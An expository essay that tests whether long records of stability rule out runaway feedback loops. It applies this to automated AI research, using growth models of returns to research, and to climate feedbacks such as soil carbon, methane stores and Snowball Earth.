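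Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used this mismatch to argue against the leading growth models of the time. In those models, every idea makes later ideas easier to find, by just enough that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. This puts the feedback loop exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth. Doubling the number of researchers should then double the growth rate, and tripling the share of workers in research should have raised American growth from 2% to at least 6%, but no such increase occurred. Alwyn Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects*, credits Jones with noticing that the prediction conflicts with postwar experience.

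Jones also argued from past stability, but his argument is much stronger than the skeptics' because the number of researchers kept rising. A loop at the threshold produces steady growth when the number of researchers is constant, so steady growth despite a rising number could rule such a loop out.

### Calculating returns from two growth rates

Jones proposed a model in which the strength of the loop can take other values. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, its central equation is

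Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it improves in a year.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52).
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the loop is at the threshold, as in the older models. If β is 1, the level of technology makes no difference to the speed of improvement. If β is 2, each doubling of technology halves the speed.

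Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = δ L^λ A^(−β).

More researchers raise the growth rate, and better technology lowers it because the easier improvements are gone. On a steady growth path, where technology and research effort each grow at a constant rate, these two effects cancel out. If L grows at a rate g_L, then L^λ grows at λg_L, while A^β grows at βg_A. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if these are equal, so

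λg_L = βg_A, and therefore g_A/g_L = λ/β.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the percentage rise in technology that eventually follows from a one per cent rise in research effort. We can calculate it from the growth rates of technology and research effort during a steady period, without knowing λ or β separately.

Growth settles onto a steady path like this by itself. If technology advances unusually fast for a few years, improvements get harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows again. If technology lags, the opposite happens. This holds for any β above zero, so steadily rising research effort produces steady growth whether improvements get harder slowly or quickly.

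### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose AI systems take over all the research, and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. With twice the efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β),

and the growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, the growth rate rises as technology improves when λ is greater than β, and falls when λ is smaller.

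This is the same as asking whether the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1, because AI has closed the loop between technology and research. A 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes technology λ/β per cent better, which in turn raises research effort by another λ/β per cent, so the returns to research are now the loop's gain. If they are 0.3, a 1 per cent increase in computing power eventually raises research effort by about 1.4 per cent, since 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43. If they are 1.5, the increases never level off.

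Consider two imaginary histories in which human research effort grows 4% a year and λ is 0.6. They differ only in β.

| | β = 2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology while people do the research | 1.2% a year, constant | 6% a year, constant |
| Returns to research | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Growth after AI researchers have doubled technology once | 0.45% a year | 6.9% a year |
| Growth after they have doubled it three times | 0.07% a year | 9.1% a year |

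Before automation, technology grows at a steady rate in both histories. Afterwards, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by 62% where β is 2 and raises it by about 15% where β is 0.4. Someone who knew only that growth had been steady for a century could not tell which would happen, but they could if they also knew that research effort had grown 4% a year, because technology grew more slowly than research effort where β is 2 and faster where β is 0.4.

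Past stability is therefore not evidence for either outcome here, but data from the steady period include the measurement that distinguishes them. Skeptics who cite a long record of steady growth usually leave out the more useful half of the data.

Acceleration can be slow even after crossing the threshold. With β at 0.4 and growth starting at 6%, the first doubling takes almost 11 years and the second more than 9. Growth takes about 60 years to reach 24% and becomes infinite in the equation after 83. An economist would call this explosive growth, but most people would not notice much acceleration in the first decade.

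A sudden speedup also doesn't mean that the loop has crossed the threshold. Suppose automation immediately multiplies research effort by ten. Since 10^0.6 is about 4, progress becomes four times as fast in both histories. Where β is 2, growth jumps from 1.2% to 4.8% a year, then falls back to 1.2% over about 45 years. Technology is then 2.7 times as advanced as when the AI researchers started. That would matter a great deal to people living then, but the loop was never strong enough to run away.

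### How the ratio can mislead

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the inference from past growth rates as part of the conventional model of an intelligence explosion. The inference depends on counting every input to the research. Suppose that in the history with 6% growth, the researchers also had better laboratories each year, so their total effort grew by 7% rather than 4%. The returns to research would then be about 0.86, below the threshold. For AI, the most obvious input to overlook is computing power for experiments.

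Epoch AI's title points to another difficulty, that researchers can't do everything at once. Research effort that grows 4% a year is only about seven times larger after 50 years. Automation might multiply it by a thousand in much less time, and nobody has measured λ under those conditions. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3 because so many AI researchers were waiting for each other's results, it would be below a β of 0.4, and growth would slow.

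The model could also underestimate AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the model describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, since better technology only supplies more AI researchers of the same quality. A laboratory could also use its AI to build more intelligent researchers, and presumably would if that worked better than running extra copies.

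The loop closes as described only if a 1% rise in A supplies 1% more research effort. This is true by definition when A measures the efficiency of AI researchers, but not when it measures crop yields or the productivity of a whole economy, so returns measured in those fields can't simply be used as estimates of the returns in AI.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

Jones's evidence has another possible explanation. In Young's model, a larger economy can develop more varieties of product, so researchers spread out over more projects. Growth could then stay steady while the total number of researchers rises, even if improving any single product gets no harder.

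Checking this requires looking at individual products, as Jones did with Nick Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The paper compares growth with research effort for the whole US economy and for narrower fields, including computer chips, crops and medicine. According to the summary in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, research effort rose substantially while research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, fell sharply across a broad range of cases. Spreading research over more products can't explain a fall within a single product.

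The table gives some of their estimates of β, which assume λ = 1. A smaller λ would lower β in proportion and leave the returns unchanged.

| What researchers improved | Period | β | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Productivity of US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
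| Number of transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |

β is above zero in every row, so constant research effort would not have sustained a constant growth rate in any of these fields. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion from this work for industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. Growth stayed steady only because societies kept adding researchers.

The bottom row is surprising because chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up the usual doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold in the same period, so chips improved far faster than improvements got harder. Density grew about 35% a year and research effort about 7%, which gives returns of 5.

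The whole economy and the chip industry are therefore rough real-world versions of the two imaginary histories. Both grew steadily for decades without a runaway, the economy at a few per cent a year and the chip industry by doubling every two years, even though the returns to research were about 16 times as high in chips as in the whole economy.

Chip design still might not run away if AI took it over, because a chip with twice as many transistors may not run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling of density supplied only 20% more AI labour, the returns of 5 would shrink to about 1.3. That is still above the threshold, but a somewhat weaker link between density and AI labour, or a lower λ, would put it below. Factories and scarce materials could also slow progress. The chip record does rule out the common inference that automated research must fizzle out because research has become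 18 times less productive.

### Loops that cross the threshold together

Each row of the table treats one field in isolation, but an AI researcher could work on many. Suppose AI labour depends equally on software and chips, so that doubling the quality of either doubles the labour that a given budget buys. Suppose also that the returns to research are 0.6 in both fields. Automating research in only one of the two fields gives a loop with a gain of 0.6, which dies out.

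If AI does both, a 1% increase in AI labour eventually makes software 0.6% better and chips 0.6% better. Together, these improvements increase AI labour by another 1.2%, which is more than the original 1%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the general case, in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. Alongside this technological loop, it includes an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

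World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simple test for the economic loop. The economy has increasing returns if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately brings back more than a dollar of output. Newman's widget manufacturer failed a similar test. In today's economy, there are soon too few people to work with extra machines, which keeps the return down. AI could change that by letting machines do more of the work themselves.

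In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. They choose the other numbers to match recent trends in AI, and growth reaches infinity within six years. The earlier example took 83 years partly because growth started more slowly. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, the time to infinity is 1 divided by the product of (λ − β) and the initial growth rate. If λ − β is 0.2, a technology that starts growing at 100% a year reaches infinity in five years.

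The six-year figure mainly shows how soon the model would have to stop working. It also comes from a simple simulation and depends heavily on the assumption that AI takes over all software research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if task automation advances quickly enough. A skeptic can accept all their mathematics and still doubt that automation will advance that quickly.

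Economists disagree about which loop matters most. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research might not do so by itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50% chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress after automation, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for building more chips. These odds are judgments by people who take an explosion seriously, not measurements, but they show that the case for acceleration doesn't depend on software alone.

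Software, chips and the rest of the economy might cross the threshold for runaway growth together even if none would alone, which is a problem for the argument from past stability. A historian could examine each separately, correctly find that none had ever run away, and still be wrong about what happens when AI connects them.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough philosophical case on the skeptics' side in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast it would grow after that. He argues against the ambitious claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to fit this claim. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years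 to increase a thousandfold.

Thorstad argues that runaway AI progress is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that it deserves a low probability until someone supplies it. This is a reasonable starting point, but what counts as extraordinary depends on the returns to research. Accelerating growth would be very strange in a field with returns of 0.3, but steady growth would need a special explanation in a field with returns of 1.5 where AIs do the research.

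Much of Thorstad's evidence concerns ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He accepts that AI systems could cope better than people with the growing amount that a researcher has to know, but points out that they would still face the shortage of easy discoveries, because it doesn't depend on who does the research.

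He is right about this, and people who expect AI to escape diminishing returns simply by being clever have no good answer. He also argues, correctly, that even a slow decline compounds into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement, but the number of AI researchers compounds too. In the history where β is 0.4 and λ is 0.6, improvements become 16 times as hard to find (2^4) after ten doublings of technology. The extra AI researchers get through 64 times as much work (2^6), so growth is four times as fast. The outcome depends on which of the two effects is larger, so diminishing returns alone do not determine it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

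Thorstad has a better objection to how believers use such evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, who helped create the computer although his abilities differed only somewhat from the average person's. Thorstad replies that this is a single early example, from a time when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns would stay high through a thousandfold improvement.

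The same objection applies to any ratio measured during a calm period. If β rose from 0.4 to 0.7 halfway through the acceleration, it would exceed a λ of 0.6 and growth would start to slow. The chip record partly answers this objection because it covers a three million-fold improvement rather than a single moment. But it doesn't cover future improvements, and Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Heat and the billions of dollars needed for new factories are further obstacles. However, a skeptic who predicts the future of AI from the last century of economic growth is also extrapolating beyond the data.

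His argument about bottlenecks uses arithmetic that computer scientists know well. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't go any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In research, this limit would rule out an endless explosion but still allow ten years of progress in one year, which would worry many of the people concerned about AI.

Finally, Thorstad argues that more computing power adds disappointingly little intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which computing power rose exponentially while performance improved only in a straight line. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. As with the chess ratings, the straight lines depend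 partly on the scale used to measure performance. Jones's equation avoids that problem by using efficiency instead of intelligence.

Together, these objections make a strong case against the claim that intelligence will certainly keep accelerating until it is thousands of times the human level. They make a much weaker case against an acceleration that lasts for a few doublings and then reaches a limit.

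### Weak links in the economy

In his 2026 essay, Jones is cautious about AI because, he argues, production is limited by its weak links, the tasks that people have to do because machines can't. This argument has little to do with ideas getting harder to find. Someone at a desktop computer today can use about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

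The idea comes from Michael Kremer, the economist who also developed the population model. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's other parts could not make up for a bad seal, however good they were.

Jones also offers the most careful version of the argument from past stability. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts his list of inventions that transformed the economy, which includes electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these also automated part of the work of finding new ideas, for example through better scientific instruments, yet apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. They are a closer parallel to AI than savings accounts or robots, because many of them helped researchers.

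One reply is that growth might have slowed without these inventions. If ideas were getting harder to find all along, new research tools and the rising number of researchers may have been just enough to offset this, so steady growth could be the result of two large, opposing effects. Another reply, as with Intel, is that people remained the bottleneck, so the feedback loop was only partly closed.

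Simple arithmetic shows why weak links delay the gains. In one standard formula, if tasks that make up a share s of the economy become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. If the share were half, output would double. At 90% it would rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Jones's own illustrative figure for the halfway case is lower. He calculates that output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs.

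*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents the detailed model behind the essay. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. So when they run the model forward, growth accelerates for at least 50 years, "despite the stability of past economic growth".

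In Jones and Tonetti's model, how much growth accelerates depends on which part of the past they use. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, but if the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Both projections fit a steady past. The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call one of their measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year.

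Critics mostly dispute how fast growth would rise. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because of earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links. The history of computers favours the economists. It is hard to think of another product that improved as much, yet computers had only a modest effect on growth. That precedent may not hold for AI, which could do much of the thinking that computers left to people.

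Building houses and running hospitals could hold back economic growth for decades without slowing a laboratory that develops AI software. The 2% gain from unlimited software refers to national income and doesn't limit how capable the software can become. The laboratory can have weak links too, such as deciding which hypothesis to test or waiting for computing power, but we can't infer how much they slow research from the growth of the US economy.

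Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits. Production needs nearly every link to improve, but someone who wants to do harm only has to break one. An AI that excels at software could help a criminal attack the financial system while the economy is still growing at its usual 2%.

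## What past climates show about limits and thresholds

Climate scientists have spent years answering a version of the argument from past stability. In the comments under *More on feedbacks* (Colose, 2010), a technical post on RealClimate, a reader called Spencer wrote that if warming amplified itself, the Earth would long ago have become like Venus. Spencer compared positive feedback to a bank account that pays 1% interest and never stops growing.

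This comparison wrongly puts the climate above the threshold. Such an account has a gain of 1.01, but in climate science, a 1% feedback means that an initial warming causes further warming 1% as large, which is a gain of 0.01. The final warming is then about 1% larger than it would have been without the feedback.

### Why warming stops

Doubling the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air traps an extra 3.7 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, about 3.2 watts more for each degree. If nothing else changed, the Earth would warm by about 1.2 °C and then lose as much heat as it gained.

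Other things do change. The air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. If ΔT₀ is the direct warming and f is the gain of all these feedbacks together, the final warming is

ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f).

With a feedback gain of 0.6, direct warming of 1.2 °C causes another 0.72 °C, then 0.43 °C, then 0.26 °C, and so on, for a total of 3 °C.

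A gain of 0.6 means that the feedbacks cancel 60% of the extra heat loss. The remaining 40%, about 1.3 watts per degree, is enough to balance the 3.7 watts after roughly 3 °C of warming. *The Planck response and the stabilization of the global surface temperature*, from the Hamburg climate research centre CLICCS, applies this to the fear that thawing permafrost will set off a runaway. Thawing permafrost adds to the warming by releasing greenhouse gases, but this effect is much weaker than the increase in heat loss.

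Past climates, which skeptics cite as evidence against positive feedback, also show that the gain is well above zero. In *Introduction to feedbacks* (2010), the first part of the same series, Colose calculates that without feedbacks it would take about five doublings of CO₂, or a 7% increase in sunlight, to turn an ice age into a warm period. At the end of the last ice age, CO₂ rose from about 190 to 280 parts per million (ppm), which is little more than half a doubling, so feedbacks, including the shrinking of the ice sheets, must have supplied most of the change.

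Setting an upper limit on the gain is harder. By the formula, gains of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 turn the same 1.2 °C into 2.4 °C, 3 °C and 4 °C. Colose notes that volcanic eruptions are much more useful for ruling out weak feedback than strong feedback. The cooling they cause ends before strong feedback has had time to show its full effect.

The formula gives an infinite temperature at a gain of 1, but Colose explains that this comes from assuming the gain never changes. In a real climate, passing 1 means the current state is no longer stable. The next stable state could be much warmer or colder, or only slightly so.

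Heat loss can also stop rising as a planet with oceans warms, because water vapour builds up in the air until the heat escaping to space reaches a maximum. One calculation that Colose cites puts this maximum at about 309 watts per square metre, and the Earth now absorbs about 240. If the Earth absorbed more than the maximum, it would keep heating up until the oceans had boiled away or the surface was hot enough to glow.

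Burning all the world's coal would not cause this, because CO₂ has little effect on the maximum. But the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably push the Earth past it in the distant future. By then the oceans will have lasted billions of years without boiling. An astronomer could predict the outcome from the Sun alone, but not from that record.

### What a stable ice age rules out

A stable climate can put an upper limit on the strength of a feedback loop, even if it can't show that there is no loop. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2025), in *Conditions for instability in the climate–carbon cycle system*, do this for a loop that runs through the soil. Soil microbes release CO₂ as they break down dead plants. Warming speeds them up, and the extra CO₂ causes more warming.

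One link in this loop is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂. It includes the feedbacks from water vapour, ice and clouds, so this loop contains other feedback loops.

Clarke's blog post *Carbon Cycle Instability* gives a deliberately naive version of the calculation. It assumes that the land holds 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon, the air holds 280 ppm of CO₂, and soil microbes work twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. If climate sensitivity is 3 °C, adding 1% to the CO₂ in the air, or about 6 billion tonnes of carbon, warms the planet by about 0.04 °C. That warming eventually causes the soil to release another 4.5 billion tonnes, a gain of about 0.76.

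The soil loop's gain reaches 1 at a climate sensitivity of 4 °C. Raising the gain of the water vapour, ice and cloud feedbacks from 0.6 to 0.7 is enough to lift the sensitivity from 3 °C to 4 °C, which takes the soil loop from comfortably stable to the edge of a runaway.

Clarke calls this estimate wrong in detail because it leaves out what removes CO₂ from the air. The ocean absorbs some of it. Plants also grow faster when the air contains more CO₂ (CO₂ fertilisation) and store some of the extra carbon. Clarke and colleagues add both effects to a model of the climate, land and ocean, and work out how high the sensitivity would have to be for a small disturbance to grow instead of dying away.

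| Conditions | Sensitivity above which the climate is unstable |
|---|---|
| CO₂ before industry (about 286 ppm), with CO₂ fertilisation | 10.9 °C |
| CO₂ before industry, without CO₂ fertilisation | just under 6 °C |
| CO₂ in the last ice age (190 ppm), without CO₂ fertilisation | about 4.5 °C |

The real climate sensitivity is likely between 2.6 °C and 3.9 °C, though some recent climate models have values as high as 6 °C. CO₂ stayed near 190 ppm for thousands of years during the coldest part of the last ice age. If that climate was stable, then a sensitivity above 4.5 °C and a complete lack of CO₂ fertilisation can't both be right.

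This doesn't rule out a sensitivity of 5 °C. If plants gain even moderately from extra CO₂, the threshold is higher, and a stable ice age is compatible with a more sensitive climate. The threshold also depends on how strongly soil responds to warming. If microbes work three times as fast, rather than twice as fast, for every 10 °C of warming, the threshold can fall within the range of sensitivities in current climate models even when plants do gain. So the stable ice age rules out certain combinations of climate sensitivity, plant response and soil response, and other evidence has to narrow down each one separately.

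The result also assumes that the ice-age climate was stable. Clarke and colleagues point out that the instability might appear only as a slow drift in CO₂ over a thousand years or more. The record therefore has to be precise enough to reveal the drift and long compared with the time the drift takes.

The researchers checked the simple model against JULES, a detailed simulation of the land surface. In each of 13 versions with different sensitivities, they added 2 ppm of CO₂ to a settled climate and ran the simulation for 5,000 years. The threshold was again 10.9 °C, give or take 0.6. This is reassuring, but the two models treat soil carbon in much the same way and could share a mistake. The runs were also too short to show whether the growth would continue or was the start of a fading oscillation.

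In the simple model with CO₂ fertilisation, passing the threshold makes CO₂ swing up and down by large amounts, but it doesn't grow forever. The soil loses carbon until it has much less left to release, plants then draw carbon back out of the air, and the cycle starts again.

Most standard climate simulations couldn't have revealed this instability, however many were run or for how long. The modellers set the path of CO₂ in advance, so extra carbon from the soil never changes the CO₂ in the simulated air, and the feedback loop stays open. Stability in these simulations is therefore no evidence that the closed loop is stable.

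An earlier study had concluded that the loop becomes less stable as CO₂ rises, because each further addition helps plants less. Using a more realistic ocean, Clarke and colleagues find that the loop becomes more stable. When the air contains little CO₂, each extra tonne is a larger fraction of the total and causes more warming. The ice age was therefore a harder test of this loop than a future with more CO₂, much as dense stars were a harder test of collider safety than the Earth. Human emissions are unlikely to trigger this instability.

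### Methane from old stores

Another feared feedback loop involves methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Large amounts of old carbon are stored in permafrost and in methane hydrates, ice-like solids found under the sea floor and ice sheets. If warming releases enough of this carbon as methane, the methane causes further warming.

Past warm periods didn't end in a methane runaway, which shows only that the gain was below 1. Petrenko, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Minimal geological methane emissions during the Younger Dryas–Preboreal abrupt warming event*, measured one link of the loop directly. They used carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, half of which decays about every 5,700 years. Wetland methane contains fresh carbon-14 from the air, but methane from very old stores contains almost none. The carbon-14 in methane from ancient air therefore shows how much of that methane came from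 old stores.

There is so little of this carbon-14 that each measurement took about 1,000 kilograms of ice. The team collected ice from Taylor Glacier in Antarctica that had trapped air during an abrupt warming about 11,600 years ago. Methane in the air rose by about 50%, but old carbon supplied at most 19% of the increase. All old sources together, including natural gas seeps, released no more than 15.4 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with total emissions of roughly 600 million tonnes a year today.

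In *Old carbon reservoirs were not important in the deglacial methane budget*, Dyonisius, Petrenko and colleagues (2020) added 11 measurements covering 15,000 to 8,000 years ago. Methane emissions from old carbon stores stayed below 19 million tonnes a year throughout. They also used the longer record to look for methane that escaped centuries or millennia after the warming, and found no sign of it.

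Geologists have found plenty of evidence that hydrates were breaking down and permafrost was thawing, but most of the methane probably never reached the air. Dyonisius and colleagues cite a case where thawing permafrost under the sea released methane at a depth of only about 30 metres, and about 90% of it was oxidised in the water. This oxidation is a reason to expect only a weak link between such releases and atmospheric methane in future too, which the absence of past runaways alone would not provide.

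Permafrost is the weakest part of the case because some of its carbon is young enough to contain carbon-14. Dyonisius and colleagues allowed for this and found that emissions from old permafrost could have reached 53 million tonnes a year, although they consider the calculation speculative.

Both teams call the end of the ice age only a partial analogue for modern warming. The world started much colder, ice sheets covered a lot of what is now permafrost, and the warming was slower. But the world warmed by about 4 °C, and parts of the Arctic later became warmer than they are today. The measurements are therefore good evidence against a large methane release from a similar warming, but weaker evidence about the hotter Arctic that most projections show for the end of this century.

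### Abrupt changes and a frozen Earth

The climate has not always been stable, and geologists have found several changes far larger or faster than anything in recorded history.

| Episode | When | Change | Speed of onset | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dansgaard–Oeschger events | About 25 times during the last ice age | Greenland warmed by 5–16 °C | Decades | Oxygen and nitrogen in ice cores |
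| Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum | 56 million years ago | The world warmed by 5–6 °C | Thousands of years | Carbon and oxygen in fossil shells |
| Snowball Earth | At least twice between 720 and 635 million years ago | Ice reached the tropics | Uncertain, perhaps centuries or millennia | Glacial rocks whose magnetism shows that they formed near the equator |

All of this evidence is indirect. For example, scientists infer past temperatures from the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms of the same element in ice cores and shells, because those proportions vary with temperature. The dates and sizes of past climate changes are therefore estimates, which are least precise for the oldest changes.

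Most explanations of the Dansgaard–Oeschger events involve Atlantic currents that carry warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. The sinking water draws more salty water north, so a strong current tends to stay strong and a weak one tends to stay weak. When the current strengthened and the sea ice retreated, Greenland warmed within decades and then stayed relatively warm for centuries or longer. The planet's average temperature changed far less, but the effects reached well beyond Greenland. When the north warmed abruptly about 14,600 years ago, methane in the air rose by more than a quarter.

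Gavin, the RealClimate author, notes that the Atlantic currents probably had two states in cold climates, but that nothing in the past 11,700 years suggests more than one. Whether the currents seem stable therefore depends on the period examined. Those 11,700 years, which include all of recorded history, would suggest that they are steady, while the ice age alone would suggest that they flip every few thousand years. This is an example of the reference-class problem, since it is not obvious which period a warmer future should be compared with.

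The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum is a less certain example of self-driven change. Trillions of tonnes of carbon entered the air and ocean, and the climate took more than 100,000 years to recover. Volcanoes probably released much of this carbon, but scientists disagree about how much came from feedbacks such as melting hydrates. The event could have been a very large external push, amplified by feedbacks whose gain stayed below 1.

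Snowball Earth is the clearest case of a runaway. Ice reflects sunlight, so more ice cools the planet, which creates still more ice. This loop is weak near the poles because there is little sunlight to reflect. As the ice advances towards the equator, each further degree of latitude covers a larger area and reflects stronger sunlight, so the gain rises. In simple climate models, the gain passes 1 when the ice reaches a latitude of roughly 30 degrees. The ice then spreads to the equator even if nothing else cools the planet, and stops when there is almost no open water left to freeze.

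The first of these two frozen periods lasted more than 50 million years. Volcanoes kept adding CO₂ to the air, and the frozen planet could remove very little of it. Eventually enough CO₂ built up to melt the ice, and the same loop then ran in reverse.

This runaway freezing is a direct counterexample to Newman's claim that no recursive process in the Earth's history has spiralled completely out of control. The Earth later recovered, and its surface looks so normal today that geologists didn't widely accept the idea of a frozen planet until the 1990s. The runaway stopped only when the planet was almost entirely frozen, though a skeptic can fairly reply that it did reach a limit and that life survived.

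Several stable climates may also be possible under the same conditions. *Alternative climatic steady states near the Permian–Triassic Boundary* describes climate simulations that used the Earth's geography from about 252 million years ago and settled into three different climates. At some levels of CO₂, all three were stable. In each of them a small push dies away, so the gain is below 1, but a large enough one can move the planet to another. A record of stability therefore shows only that a climate can withstand pushes of the sizes it has already received.

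### Changes that come too fast

Some systems tip because conditions change too quickly, even if the same change would be harmless at a slower pace. Scientists call this rate-induced tipping.

Imagine an ecosystem that moves towards a resting point set by the climate. It closes the gap with a time constant of 50 years, and it collapses if it falls more than 1 unit behind. Suppose the climate warms enough to move the resting point by 3 units. If the warming takes 1,000 years, the ecosystem never falls more than 0.15 units behind, so it survives. If the same warming takes 100 years, the gap would grow to about 1.3 units, so the ecosystem collapses.

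Peat may behave like this. Microbes give off heat as they break it down. If the air warms slowly, the heat escapes and the peat gradually loses carbon. In some models, if the air warms fast enough, heat builds up inside the peat, so the microbes work faster and produce still more heat.

Slow changes in the past are weak evidence about this kind of tipping. At the end of the last ice age, CO₂ rose by roughly 80 ppm in about 7,000 years, or a little over 1 ppm per century. It now rises by more than 2 ppm per year, roughly 200 times as fast. Even during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, carbon probably entered the air at about a tenth of today's rate. Calculations like those of Clarke and colleagues don't resolve the question either, because they test whether a settled climate recovers from a small disturbance, not whether it can keep up with rapid change.

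The speed of warming matters more for some systems than for others. Greenland warmed very quickly during the abrupt events, so the methane measurements cover at least one kind of fast regional warming. Hydrates under the sea floor can take hundreds or thousands of years to respond, which makes a sudden release less likely however fast the air warms. Faster warming makes past climates less reassuring, but it doesn't show that any particular system is about to tip.

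Recent assessments are more pessimistic than older ones. In *Course correction needed quickly to avoid pathway to 'hothouse Earth' scenario*, Lundeberg (2026) reports that a team led by William Ripple of Oregon State University reviewed research on climate feedback loops and 16 tipping elements, which are parts of the Earth system that may become unstable beyond certain temperatures. The team concluded that several of these elements seem closer to destabilising than scientists had thought, and that feedbacks could put the planet on a "hothouse" path.

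The warning about a hothouse path is consistent with CLICCS's conclusion about heat loss, since such a path is not a Venus-like runaway. One part of the climate can pass a threshold while the gain for the whole planet stays below 1. The surface of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, is cold partly because it is so high. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Gavin points out that if the ice sheet disappeared, it probably wouldn't grow back even in today's climate. Arctic summer sea ice, by contrast, could return within about a decade if the world cooled.

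Gavin also gives the Antarctic ozone hole as an example of a threshold nobody had foreseen. Chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice particles destroyed ozone far more efficiently than scientists had expected. The ozone layer's long history was little help in predicting this, because the air had never contained so much of the industrial chemicals that supplied the chlorine.

### Stabilising feedbacks and luck

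The Earth has stayed habitable for three or four billion years while the Sun has become about 30% brighter. This needs an explanation, because the Earth could have become uninhabitable in far less time. If 25% more carbon had entered the air and oceans than left them, the oceans could have boiled away within a few tens of millions of years. An equal imbalance in the other direction could have frozen them within a few million years.

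The usual explanation is a natural thermostat. Rain dissolves certain rocks faster in a warm, wet climate, and the reactions remove CO₂ from the air. This cools the planet, which slows the reactions.

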